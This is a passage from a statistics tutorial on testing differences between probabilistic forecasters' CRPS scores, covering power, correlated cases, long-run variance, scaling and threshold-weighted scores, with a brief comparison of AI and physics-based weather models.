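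If B's mean is instead too high by 0.4, the expected losses and δ stay the same. The two scores now rise and fall nearly together from day to day, so σ falls to about 0.1/√3, or 0.058, and about 40 cases are enough. Under the same small-error approximation, biases of sizes a and b require about 33/(a − b)² cases if they have opposite signs and 33/(a + b)² if they have the same sign. Two forecasters with similar average scores can therefore be easy or nearly impossible to separate, and which it is can be judged from the standard deviation of d but not from that of the individual scores.

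Because the loss is quadratic, a change in bias also matters more if the bias is already large. Leutbecher and Haiden, in *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill*, describe an update to ECMWF's weather model that raised the CRPS of five-day temperature forecasts high above the tropics by several percent. They attribute 86% of the increase to a change in bias of less than 0.1 K. This small change had a large effect because the bias was already about as large as the standard deviation of the forecast error.

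### How to read a non-rejection

In a small sample, a non-rejection is only weak evidence that δ is zero. With 40 cases and a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.2 in B's favor, the test fails to reject 76% of the time. It fails to reject 95% of the time if the forecasters are equally good, so a non-rejection is only 1.25 times as likely when they are equal as when B has this advantage. With 400 cases, the test fails to detect the same advantage only 2% of the time, and a non-rejection is about 46 times as likely when the forecasters are equal as when B is better.

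A confidence interval for δ gives this information. In the 40-day worked example, the interval ran from −0.03 to 0.13 degrees. If 1,600 days with the same standard deviation had given a mean difference of 0.005 degrees, the test would again not reject, but the interval would run from −0.007 to 0.017. A user who regards differences below 0.02 degrees as unimportant could then treat the forecasters as equivalent, whereas the 40-day interval leaves open whether B is slightly worse, equal or much better. Analysts should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter to them, because otherwise they cannot tell whether the interval rules out differences that matter.

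A non-rejection is also not a reason to prefer the forecaster with the worse score. The economist Kunst notes that researchers since Diebold and Mariano have customarily added a significance test to forecast comparisons, often because they have to, and suggests that this may have led many to doubt the better-scoring forecaster whenever the difference is not significant. For a user who must pick one forecaster and can switch at no cost, the average score is still the best guide. With a ratio of 0.2 and 40 cases, the better forecaster has the lower average CRPS in about 90% of samples, although the test detects the advantage in only 24%. Someone who would have to pay for a new forecasting system has good reason to ask for stronger evidence.

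Some analysts respond to a non-rejection by calculating the test's power at the observed gap, but this adds no information beyond the p-value. In the worked example, t was 1.26 and the p-value 0.21, and putting the observed gap and standard deviation into the power formula gives 24%. Any other comparison with a t of 1.26 and a large enough sample would give the same figure. A power calculation is informative only if δ comes from somewhere else, such as an earlier long record or the smallest gap that would matter to users.

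### Why significant gaps from small samples are too large

With 40 cases and σ = 0.25, the standard error is 0.0395 degrees, so only an observed gap above about 0.078 is significant (0.080 with Student's t distribution). If B's true advantage is 0.05, every significant result in B's favour overstates it by at least 55%. The average difference d̄ is still an unbiased estimate of δ over all samples. The exaggeration arises when analysts report, publish or act on only the significant results.

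The table shows this for several sample sizes, always with a true gap of 0.05 degrees, σ = 0.25 and the normal approximation.

| Cases | Power | Smallest significant gap | Average significant gap in B's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| 40 | 24% | 0.078 | 0.101 |
| 80 | 43% | 0.055 | 0.075 |
| 160 | 72% | 0.039 | 0.059 |
| 400 | 98% | 0.024 | 0.051 |

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the average factor by which significant estimates overstate the true effect the exaggeration ratio. The ratio is 1.12 at 80% power and 2.0 at 24% power, and they find that it becomes a problem once power falls below about 50%. If the true gap is 0.05 degrees but a 40-day comparison finds a significant gap of 0.10, an analyst who plans a follow-up study around the larger figure would calculate that 49 cases are enough. That follow-up would have 29% power.

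Below about 10% power, a significant result may even favour the wrong forecaster. For example, with 40 cases and the pair whose means are off by +0.5 and −0.4, the test favours B, the better forecaster, in about 5% of samples and A in about 1%. Roughly one significant result in five therefore favours the wrong forecaster, and the significant gaps are on average about eight times the true gap. Gelman and Carlin obtain nearly the same figures for a published claim, based on a survey of 2,972 people, that attractive parents have more daughters. The estimated difference was 8 percentage points (p = 0.015), but earlier research on sex ratios suggested that the true difference was well under one point. Even if it were a full point, 19% of significant results from such a study would have the wrong sign.

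Ashley gives a case in which a significant result from a small sample depended on one observation. Two models of the US wheat market, one built on Kansas City prices and one on Chicago prices, forecast domestic consumption over 16 quarters. The Kansas City model had a 19% lower mean squared error, and a bootstrap test, which resamples the observed errors, put the p-value between about 0.3% and 3%. Both models made an extreme error in the third quarter of 1996. Without that quarter, the improvement was 15% and the median p-value was 8%.

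To calculate an exaggeration ratio, an analyst has to assume a value for the true gap, which Gelman and Carlin insist should come from information outside the study. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a later critique, argues that these ratios help little in designing studies or interpreting results. It recommends instead testing whether the effect exceeds a minimum size that matters, and reporting the critical effect size, the smallest observed effect that could have been significant. For the 40-day comparison, the critical effect size is 0.078 degrees, which the analyst can calculate from σ and n without guessing δ. A reader who thinks B's advantage is unlikely to exceed 0.05 degrees can then see that a significant result would have to be an overestimate.

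## Correlated cases, unequal cases and the effective sample size

The sample sizes in the previous section hold if the cases are independent and their score differences have about the same scale. Many forecast records do not meet these conditions. Scores of five-day forecasts are correlated from one day to the next, and a record that mixes small and large countries contains score differences of very unequal size. The effective sample size of a record is the number of independent cases of similar scale that would give the test the same power. In these records, it is smaller than the actual number of cases.

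### Why forecasts several steps ahead give correlated scores

Suppose that every day A and B forecast the temperature three days ahead. On Monday they forecast Thursday's temperature, and on Tuesday Friday's. If a cold front forms unexpectedly on Wednesday and lasts until Friday, the forecasts for both days are too warm. If A's forecasts are usually warmer than B's, A scores worse than B on both days, so the two values of d are correlated. The forecasts for Saturday, which A and B issue on Wednesday, can take the front into account.

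The errors of ideal forecasts h steps ahead are correlated only between cases fewer than h steps apart. Score differences can stay correlated over longer gaps because the forecasts may not be ideal, the models may be wrong, and forecasters estimate model parameters from past data (Shin and Schor, 2026, *ForeComp*).

Let γ_j be the covariance between the values of d for two cases j steps apart, so that γ₀ is σ². For large n, the variance of d̄ is ω²/n, where

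ω² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …)

is the long-run variance. The effective sample size is nσ²/ω². If neighbouring cases have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step, ω² is 1 + 2(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 3 times σ². A record of 160 days then carries as much information as 53 independent days.

In the worked example with 160 days, a mean difference of 0.05 degrees gave a t of 2.53. With this correlation, the standard error is √3 times as large, so t falls to 1.46 and the p-value rises from 0.01 to 0.14. If 0.05 is B's true advantage, power falls from 72% to 31%, and 80% power requires about 590 days instead of 196. If the two forecasters were equally good and the analyst ignored the correlation, a nominal 5% test would reject in about 26% of samples.

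How much ω² exceeds σ² depends on how quickly the correlation decays. If independent shocks of equal variance occur every day, and the error of an h-day forecast is the sum of the last h shocks, then errors j days apart have a correlation of (h − j)/h for j up to h. If the score differences are proportional to these errors, ω² equals hσ², so a daily record of ten-day forecasts needs ten times as many cases as a record of independent cases to give the same power.

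It also depends on how the two forecasts differ. Suppose the outcome's deviations from B's correct forecast have a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring days, halving with each further day. Under the small-error approximations of the previous section, ω² is about 2.9 times σ² if A's mean is wrong but about 1.6 times σ² if A's spread is wrong. The ratio is smaller for a spread error because d then depends on the size of the deviation but not on its sign, and the sizes are less correlated between days than the signed deviations.

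### Estimating the long-run variance

The analyst has to estimate ω² from the n values of d. The sample covariance at lag j is

γ̂_j = (1/n) Σ (d_t − d̄)(d_{t+j} − d̄),

where the sum runs over the n − j pairs of cases that are j steps apart. Diebold and Mariano's estimator includes the lags at which the errors of ideal forecasts can be correlated:

ω̂² = γ̂₀ + 2(γ̂₁ + … + γ̂_{h−1}).

The test statistic is then √n·d̄/ω̂. For one-step forecasts no covariances enter, and the estimator is the ordinary sample variance.

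In small samples this estimate is too low on average. The deviations d_t − d̄ add up to exactly zero, so a positive deviation in one case makes the others slightly negative on average. Even if the cases are independent, each product (d_t − d̄)(d_{t+j} − d̄) therefore has mean −σ²/n instead of zero. Adding up all the terms gives, for independent cases,

E ω̂² = σ² · [n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n] / n.

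With six-step forecasts and 16 cases, the estimated variance is on average 0.43 times the true variance, which makes the test statistic too large and produces too many false rejections.

The correction by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, which the section on the Diebold–Mariano test gave for one-step forecasts, removes this bias. For forecasts h steps ahead it multiplies the test statistic by

√([n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n] / n)

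For correlated cases the correction is only approximate, because the bias then also depends on the unknown covariances.

### Negative variance estimates

The estimate ω̂² can be negative. Suppose four two-step forecasts give d values of 0.3, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.1. Then γ̂₀ is 0.04, γ̂₁ is −0.03 and ω̂² is 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02, so the test statistic cannot be computed. The correction does not fix this, because it only rescales the statistic.

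Diebold and Mariano expected negative variance estimates to be rare, and early simulations seemed to confirm this, but those simulations covered forecasts only up to two steps ahead. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated longer horizons, with 10,000 samples for each setting, normal forecast errors and squared-error loss. When the errors were uncorrelated, the variance estimate for six-step forecasts was negative in 42% of samples of 8 cases, 22% of samples of 16, 8.5% of samples of 32 and 1.7% of samples of 64. Strong correlation between the errors lowered these shares somewhat. In a simulation modelled on forecasts of euro-area inflation 12 quarters ahead, with 21 cases, about a third of the estimates were negative.

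The shares were almost the same for a test that defined d differently, and Harvey and colleagues conclude that the sample size, the correlation and the number of covariances matter more than the form of d. The problem should therefore be about as common with the CRPS.

Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes the test reject automatically. In the simulations with uncorrelated errors, six-step forecasts and 16 cases, a two-sided test at the 10% level then had a size of 34%. Never rejecting when the estimate is negative reduced the size to 12%, but the test then cannot detect a real difference in those samples.

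Another common solution is to give the covariances weights that decline with the lag. The Bartlett kernel uses

ω̂² = γ̂₀ + 2 Σ (1 − j/M) γ̂_j, for j from 1 to M − 1,

where M, the bandwidth, sets how many lags enter. This estimate is never negative. However, it shrinks every covariance it includes and leaves out the rest, so with positive correlation it is usually too low. When Harvey and colleagues used it with the ordinary critical values from Student's t distribution, the size in the same setting was 23%, and with strongly correlated errors it was 31%.

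A larger M leaves out less of the correlation but makes the estimate ω̂² noisier. Even if ω̂² is right on average, a sample in which it happens to be too low easily gives a large test statistic, and the ordinary critical values do not allow for this much noise.

### Fixed-smoothing critical values

The usual theory assumes that the estimate of ω² becomes exact as n grows, and so uses the normal distribution. Fixed-smoothing methods, which come in two main forms, drop this assumption and derive critical values that account for the noise in the variance estimate.

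The fixed-b method uses the Bartlett kernel and holds the ratio b = M/n constant as n grows. The test statistic then has a non-normal limiting distribution that depends on b. For a two-sided 5% test, the economists Kiefer and Vogelsang approximate the critical value by

1.96 + 2.9694b + 0.4160b² − 0.5324b³.

With 40 cases and M = 6, b is 0.15 and the critical value is 2.41. With M = 9, the critical value is 2.64. M = n is also allowed and gives a critical value of 4.81.

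The fixed-m method estimates ω² from the slow swings in d. For each whole number j from 1 to m, compute

a_j = √(2/n) Σ d_t cos(2πjt/n),

and b_j in the same way with a sine. These numbers measure how strongly d rises and falls in waves that complete j cycles over the sample. If the cases are independent, a_j² and b_j² each have mean σ². Positive correlation makes slow swings larger and raises the means to about ω². The estimate is the average of the 2m squares, a weighted periodogram estimate, and the critical value comes from Student's t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. With m = 3 there are six degrees of freedom and the two-sided 5% critical value is 2.45.

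Coroneo, Iacone and Profumo (2022), in *Density forecast comparison in small samples*, tested both methods on simulated probabilistic forecasts. The outcome always falls in the middle of three bins. A puts a random probability on the left-hand bin and the rest on the middle one, and B does the same with the right-hand bin. Each misplaced probability is the sum of Q + 1 random numbers, and neighbouring cases share Q of these, so the score differences are correlated between cases up to Q steps apart. The random numbers for A and B come from the same distribution, so the two forecasts are equally good.

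The forecasts were scored with the quadratic probability score, which sums the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcome over the bins. For these forecasts, the difference in that score is exactly twice the difference in the ranked probability score, the counterpart of the CRPS for bins, so the two scores give identical test statistics. The table shows how often one-sided 5% tests rejected the null hypothesis in 10,000 samples of 40 cases.

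| Variance estimate | Critical value | Q = 0 | Q = 1 | Q = 2 | Q = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett, M = 6 | normal | 7.9% | 8.9% | 9.8% | 11.6% |
| Bartlett, M = 6 | fixed-b | 4.5% | 5.2% | 5.8% | 7.5% |
| Bartlett, M = 40 | normal | 20.4% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 23.2% |
| Bartlett, M = 40 | fixed-b | 4.9% | 5.4% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| Periodogram, m = 3 | normal | 7.5% | 7.7% | 7.8% | 9.1% |
| Periodogram, m = 3 | Student's t, 6 degrees of freedom | 5.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 6.2% |

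Each pair of rows uses the same test statistic, so the improvement comes entirely from the critical value. But the new critical values cannot correct an estimate that misses the correlation. With m = 11, the periodogram estimate also includes fast fluctuations, which positive correlation makes smaller, and at Q = 3 the test rejected 15.8% of the time despite its adjusted critical value. With 80 cases, the test with M = 8 and fixed-b critical values had a size between 4.7% and 6.0%.

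Coroneo and colleagues recommend setting M to √n and m to the cube root of n, both rounded down. Correlation in real score differences can be much stronger than in their simulation. In their application to the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, the first-order correlation of the ranked probability score differences ranged from about zero to 0.86.

### The trade-off between size and power

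A larger critical value reduces power. If the values of d are independent and normal with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.45, the paired t-test reaches 80% power with about 41 cases, and the periodogram test with m = 3 needs about 56. The periodogram test's protection against correlation requires extra cases even when the values are uncorrelated.

The ForeComp software by Shin and Schor shows the trade-off between false rejections and power for a given data set. For each bandwidth M, it fits a time-series model to the observed score differences, simulates from that model with the mean set to zero, and records how far the false rejection rate of the fixed-b test is from 5%. It also records the largest loss of power compared with a test that uses the true ω². As M grows, the fixed-b test generally makes fewer excess false rejections but loses more power.

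Shin and Schor illustrate this by comparing US forecasters' estimates of current-quarter output growth with a no-change forecast, using squared error over 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The original Diebold–Mariano statistic is 2.79, above the normal critical value of 1.96. The Bartlett statistic with M = 9, the software's default, is 2.26, below its fixed-b critical value of 2.64. The fixed-b test rejects only when M is 3 or less. Plotting the results against M can show how fragile they are, but both M and the test should be chosen before the analysis.

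Shin and Schor also simulated 5,000 samples per setting to compare a forecast of zero with a rolling average of past outcomes. The differences in squared error can be correlated far beyond the forecast horizon. The table gives the size of two-sided 5% tests with 75 cases, and the power of one-step comparisons after each critical value is adjusted to make the size exactly 5%.

| Test | Size, 1 step ahead | Size, 12 steps ahead | Adjusted power, 75 cases | Adjusted power, 1,000 cases |
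|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Diebold–Mariano | 4.7% | 16.0% | 8.6% | 75.1% |
| With Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold correction | 4.2% | 10.8% | 8.6% | 75.1% |
| Bartlett, small M, normal critical value | 5.9% | 12.7% | 10.4% | 76.6% |
| Bartlett, large M, normal critical value | 9.9% | 11.8% | 12.7% | 80.6% |
| Bartlett, large M, fixed-b critical value | 4.4% | 5.2% | 12.7% | 80.6% |
| t-test on the means of two blocks | 5.1% | 4.6% | 8.5% | 19.4% |

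The last test splits the record into two consecutive halves and treats their mean differences as two independent observations. It controls size without estimating ω² but has very little power. Using ten blocks instead of two raises the adjusted power at 1,000 cases to 70.9%.

Shin and Schor conclude that fixed-smoothing methods control size without a meaningful loss of power. Their evidence for small samples is weak, since no test in the table exceeds 13% power with 75 cases. Harvey and colleagues did find a loss of power in one-step comparisons without correlation. With 16 cases, the test with the Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold correction had an adjusted power of 82%, compared with 66% for the periodogram test. For six-step forecasts, the periodogram test had more power, at 63%, compared with 44% for the version of the corrected test that never rejects when the variance estimate is negative.

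The two studies differ mainly in whether one-step score differences are correlated. The corrected Diebold–Mariano test is the better choice if there is good reason to believe they are uncorrelated. A fixed-smoothing test is safer for forecasts several steps ahead, or if the score differences visibly move in waves.

### Cases of unequal spread

Independent cases can also carry unequal amounts of information. The CRPS has the units of the outcome, so doubling every outcome and forecast doubles every score. If the errors of A and B relative to the spread of the outcome stay the same from calm to volatile periods, d grows in proportion to that spread.

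Write d = τu, where τ is the spread of the case and u is the score difference relative to it, and suppose u is independent of τ. The mean of d is then the mean of τ times the mean of u. If the mean of u is small compared with its standard deviation, the variance of d is approximately the mean of τ² times the variance of u. Let c be the coefficient of variation of the spread, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. The mean of τ² is 1 + c² times the squared mean of τ, so the signal-to-noise ratio δ/σ is smaller than that of u by a factor of √(1 + c²). The effective sample size is therefore about

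n/(1 + c²).

For example, suppose one case in ten has ten times the spread of the others. Then c² is 2.02, and the effective sample size is a third of n, the same reduction that the correlation of 0.5 caused above. The wide cases contribute about half of the mean difference but 92% of its variance, so the test result depends almost entirely on a tenth of the record.

Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, show that this dominance is a general property of the CRPS, because for small errors of the same relative size, the expected loss grows in proportion to the spread. In their example of pedestrian counts on 227 street segments in Stockholm, leaving out the roughly 20 segments with the highest expected counts halves the average CRPS.

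They also simulated series of 600 outcomes with a standard deviation that drifts over time, as in financial returns. Over 500 series, they recorded how often the true model had a better average score than two models whose standard deviations were too large and too small by a fixed fraction. The CRPS favored the true model considerably less often than the logarithmic score did. Changing the units only adds a constant to the logarithmic score, and this constant cancels in the difference between two models' scores. The logarithm of the spread has a long-run variance of 2.56 in this simulation, so 1 + c² is about 13 and the formula gives an effective sample size of only 46 for the 600 cases.

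### Scaling by a quantity fixed before the outcome

Dividing each d by the spread of its case would give u and restore the effective sample size to n. In practice the spread is unknown, but dividing by an approximation recovers most of the loss. If the ratio of the true spread to the chosen scale has a coefficient of variation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 92% of n.

Dividing the score by a quantity fixed before the outcome keeps it proper, because this only changes the unit of measurement. The divisor can be the standard deviation of a place's past outcomes, its population, the last observed value, or the average CRPS of a simple reference forecast over an earlier period. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) mention in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that the M4 and M5 forecasting competitions used scaled scores for intervals and quantiles.

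A similar method, dividing the CRPS by the outcome itself, makes the score improper. Suppose the outcome is 10 or 30 with equal probability, and a forecaster puts probability p on 10 and the rest on 30. The CRPS is 20(1 − p)² if the outcome is 10 and 20p² if it is 30. After division by the outcome, the expected score is (1 − p)² + p²/3, which is lowest at p = 0.75. It is 0.25 there and 0.33 at the honest forecast of p = 0.5, because the same CRPS counts three times as much when the outcome is 10 as when it is 30.

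Dividing each score by the spread of its forecast is no better. If the outcome is standard normal, the correct forecast has an expected CRPS of 0.564, and dividing by its standard deviation of 1 changes nothing. A forecast with the right mean and a standard deviation of 10 has a much worse expected CRPS of 2.38, but dividing by 10 reduces it to 0.238, so the rule rewards vague forecasts. The scale must therefore be the same for A and B and not depend on either forecast.

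Scaling also changes the null hypothesis. Suppose B's expected CRPS is 0.01 degrees lower than A's in 90% of cases, where the spread is 1 degree, and 0.2 degrees higher in the other 10%, where the spread is 10 degrees. A's mean CRPS is 0.011 degrees lower, but after each score is divided by the spread, B's mean is lower by 0.007.

The right comparison depends on how the forecasts will be used. Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, argue for giving locations equal importance when forecasting extreme rainfall across a region, because the infrastructure in each place has adapted to the local scale of events. Bolin and Wallin prefer the unscaled score for disease counts in counties of different sizes, because weighting counties equally would give a person in a small county more weight than a person in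 a large one.

### The scaled CRPS

Bolin and Wallin offer a score that does the scaling itself and stays proper. With the sign reversed so that lower is better, their scaled CRPS is

E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are again independent draws from the forecast. The first term measures the distance to the outcome in units of the forecast's own spread, and the logarithm charges for spread, so that a forecaster cannot gain by being vague. In the example with the standard normal outcome, the honest forecast has an expected score of 1.06 and the forecast with a standard deviation of 10 has 1.92. The score needs only the two averages that the CRPS already uses, so it works for ensembles.

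In the simulation with drifting spread, the scaled CRPS picked the true model almost exactly as often as the logarithmic score. Bolin and Wallin also simulated 100 or 200 points on a map and predicted each from the others. Isolated points are harder to predict, so their forecasts have a wider spread. The scaled CRPS again picked the true model more often than the CRPS.

The scaled CRPS is undefined for a single-number forecast or an ensemble whose members are all equal, because the spread in the denominator is then zero. It also has no unit, so a difference of 0.05 is hard to explain to a user who thinks in degrees.

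### Scoring on a log scale

For quantities that grow by percentages, such as infections in an epidemic, another option is to compute the CRPS on the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, show that the result is roughly a relative error. A forecast of 110 for an outcome of 100 and a forecast of 11,000 for an outcome of 10,000 have absolute errors of 10 and 1,000, but both are off by 0.095 on the log scale. The score stays proper because the transformation only changes the quantity being forecast. Taking the logarithm of the CRPS itself makes the score improper, and in their example it favours a forecast whose spread is 10% too narrow.

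If the standard deviation of the outcome is proportional to its mean, the log-scale CRPS of an ideal forecast is about the same whether the mean is small or large. Bosse and colleagues checked this on forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations from March 2021 to December 2022. On the original scale, the score was about seven to eight times as large when the forecast median was ten times as large. On the log scale, the score hardly depended on the median, though it was slightly higher for small counts.

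The log transformation noticeably changed the ranking of the models. Models scored worst on the original scale when they predicted further growth after a peak, while the log scale penalized them more for failing to predict an upswing from low numbers. Zeros have no logarithm, so the usual remedy is to add a constant to every forecast and outcome. With a constant of 1, the scores were fairly even across locations, but with 0.001 the smallest locations dominated the average.

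### Pooling correlated series or places

Pooling many places or series seems an easy way to enlarge a small sample, but places share weather systems, recessions and epidemics. Suppose that on each date there are k places whose score differences have the same variance and a correlation of ρ with one another. The variance of their average is then σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k, so the k places are worth

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

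independent ones. With 32 places and a correlation of 0.3 this is 3.1, and no number of places can bring it above 1/ρ, or 3.3.

Before exclusions, the COVID-19 data cover 92 weeks in 32 places, which gives 2,944 score differences. If these had this correlation and an analyst treated them as independent, the standard error would be too small by a factor of 3.2, and a 5% test would reject a true null hypothesis about 54% of the time.

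The simplest remedy is to average the score differences over the places on each date and apply the test to the 92 averages. The analyst does not have to estimate the correlation between places, because the variation of the averages from week to week already reflects it. If the places differ greatly in size, the analyst needs to scale the scores before averaging, because otherwise a few large countries determine each week's average.

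The weekly averages will usually also be correlated over time, so the test should use their long-run variance and, with only 92 weeks, fixed-smoothing critical values. If the correlation between consecutive weeks is 0.5 and halves with each additional week of lag, the 92 weeks carry as much information as about 31 independent weeks, and the 2,944 score differences as much as about 95 independent ones.

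## Scores weighted towards a tail or threshold

Many users care more about some outcomes than others. A flood agency needs good forecasts of high river levels and a bank needs good forecasts of large losses, while accurate forecasts of ordinary days matter less to both. Comparing forecasters for these users by averaging the CRPS over only the cases with extreme outcomes can favour a forecaster who is wrong nearly all the time.

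### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch and colleagues demonstrate this by simulating outcomes whose mean μ changes. Each outcome is normal with mean μ and variance 2/3, and μ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/3, so the long-run distribution is standard normal. The "perfect" forecaster knows μ, and the "unconditional" forecaster does not. A third forecaster, the "extremist", also knows μ but deliberately adds 2.5 to it. The table gives their mean scores over all outcomes and over the top 5%, which are those above 1.64.

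| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, top 5% | Log score, all outcomes | Log score, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster on all outcomes but the best on the top 5%. Outcomes above 1.64 average about 2.06, but they are that high partly by chance, and μ in those cases averages only 0.69, a third as much. The perfect forecast is therefore centred about 1.4 too low in these cases, and the extremist's about 1.1 too high. Nobody could have known beforehand which cases would turn out extreme, so the perfect forecaster made no mistake.

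Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. If people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy. The effect depends on how predictable the outcome is. When μ explains most of the variation, the perfect forecast is close to even the extreme outcomes, so it also scores best on the top 5%.

The public often judges forecasters this way. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison each, after a 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila killed 309 people and the public had not been warned. The scientists were acquitted in 2015.

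Only selecting cases by their outcome causes this problem, so cases can still be selected by information available at the time of the forecast, such as the season or the forecast itself.

### Why a weight on the outcome is improper

Restricting the average to outcomes above a threshold r ranks forecasters in the same way as multiplying each score by a weight w(y) that is 1 if y is at least r and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by any weight that varies with the outcome makes a proper score improper. Let g be the true density, S the original score and W the average weight, ∫ w(y)g(y) dy. The expected weighted score is then

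E[w(Y) S(F, Y)] = ∫ w(y) g(y) S(F, y) dy = W · E S(F, Z),

where Z is a random variable with density w(y)g(y)/W. A proper S is best on average for a forecaster who reports the distribution of Z, and the outcome has a different distribution.

With the indicator weight, Z is the outcome given that it exceeds r. A forecaster who believes the outcome has a 5% chance of exceeding r therefore gets the best expected score by reporting a 100% chance. Gradual weights have the same flaw. If the outcome is standard normal and the weight is e^(y/2), the forecast with the best expected score is a normal distribution with the correct standard deviation but a mean of 0.5.

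Amisano and Giacomini (2007) proposed a test based on the logarithmic score multiplied by a weight that depends on the outcome. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, pointed out that forecasters can improve their expected result on such a test by reporting a forecast they do not believe. They proposed weighted versions of the CRPS that remain proper.

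### The threshold-weighted CRPS

The CRPS adds up Brier scores over all values x. The threshold-weighted CRPS gives each x its own weight:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

The idea dates to the 1976 paper in which Matheson and Winkler introduced the CRPS. They remarked that an experimenter might make w higher in regions "of particular interest" (quoted in *Weighted scoring rules*, a page of the scoringrules software documentation).

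The weight w(x) depends on the variable of integration x, not on the outcome. The Brier score at each x is proper, so integrating these scores with fixed, non-negative weights also gives a proper score. The expected loss from forecasting F instead of the true distribution G is ∫ w(x)(F(x) − G(x))² dx, which is never negative.

For an upper tail, the usual choice is the indicator weight, which is 1 from r upwards and 0 below. The score then depends on the outcome as follows:

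- If y is below r, the score is ∫ (1 − F(x))² dx over all x above r. It is the same for every such outcome and charges the forecaster for any probability placed above r.
- If y is above r, the score is ∫ F(x)² dx from r to y plus ∫ (1 − F(x))² dx from y upwards.

The threshold-weighted CRPS scores every case, including those without an extreme outcome, so it penalizes a forecaster who always predicts extremes for the false alarms. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues with r = 1.64, its mean is 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the unconditional one and 0.575 for the extremist. The unweighted CRPS ranks the three in the same order, but the weighted scores of the perfect and unconditional forecasters are very close, because knowing μ helps little with outcomes this rare.

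With the indicator weight, two forecasts that agree from r upwards get the same score however much they differ below r. A common smooth weight that avoids this is Φ((x − r)/s), which rises from 0 to 1 around r, more gradually if s is larger. It is positive everywhere, so only the true distribution gets the best expected score. With s = 1, the three forecasters score 0.053, 0.062 and 0.673.

Analysts should fix the threshold before they see the outcomes, for instance at a high quantile of an older record. If the threshold differs between places, they can subtract each place's threshold from its forecasts and outcomes and use r = 0 everywhere.

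### Clipping the forecast and the outcome

The threshold-weighted CRPS is also an ordinary CRPS computed on transformed values. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022), in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*, show that

twCRPS(F, y) = E|v(X) − v(y)| − ½ E|v(X) − v(X′)|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast and v is any function whose slope is w. The distance between two values x and x′ is then the total weight between them. For the upper-tail indicator, v(x) = max(x, r), so the transformation clips all values below r to r and leaves the others alone. For a lower tail it is min(x, r), and for an interval from a to b it clips at both ends. Allen (2023), in *Weighted scoringRules*, lists the functions for smooth weights too. For the weight Φ((x − r)/s), v(x) is (x − r)Φ((x − r)/s) + sφ((x − r)/s).

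The formula makes the score easy to compute for an ensemble. Suppose a four-member ensemble forecasts maximum temperatures of 20, 22, 24 and 27 °C, the threshold is 25 °C and the observed maximum is 26 °C.

1. Clipping at 25 turns the members into 25, 25, 25 and 27. The outcome stays at 26.
2. Each clipped member is 1 degree from the outcome, so the average distance is 1.
3. Of the 16 ordered pairs of members, six are 2 degrees apart and the rest are 0 apart. The sum is 12, and dividing it by 2 × 4² gives 0.375.
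4. The score is 1 − 0.375 = 0.625 degrees.

The integral gives the same result. F is 0.75 between 25 and 27 °C, so the score is 0.75² = 0.5625 for the degree below the outcome plus 0.25² = 0.0625 for the degree above it. If the maximum had been 22 °C or 15 °C, the clipped outcome would be 25 °C, the average distance 0.5 and the score 0.125.

Clipping turns a second ensemble of 19, 21, 23 and 25 °C into four values of 25 °C. This ensemble scores 0 on every day with a maximum up to 25 °C and 1 when the maximum is 26 °C, so it does slightly better than the first ensemble on most days and worse by a larger margin on the rare hot ones.

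### Records and AI weather models

Some comparisons of AI weather models, which learn from past weather, with physics-based ones have run into the forecaster's dilemma by using only cases in which a weather record was broken. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) instead apply the threshold-weighted CRPS to all cases. They first convert the models' single-number forecasts into distributions by a statistical fit to the outcomes.

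Evaluating only the heat, cold and wind records observed in 2022 favoured HRES, ECMWF's physics-based model, over the AI models. Under the threshold-weighted score, HRES was best at short lead times but no longer consistently beat the AI models. The AI models forecast records less often than HRES, so they missed more records and raised fewer false alarms. This fits their training on squared error, which rewards forecasts close to the average.

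The weighting explains only part of the change in ranking. The statistical fit also removes systematic errors from each model's forecasts, and Biegert and colleagues attribute the differences in ranking mainly to these errors. The scores therefore measure how much information about extremes the forecasts contain, and a user who relies on the uncorrected forecasts may get worse results.

### Weighting quantile levels

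Gneiting and Ranjan also put weights into the quantile form of the CRPS. The quantile-weighted CRPS is

qwCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(α) 2ρ_α(y − Q(α)) dα, for α from 0 to 1,

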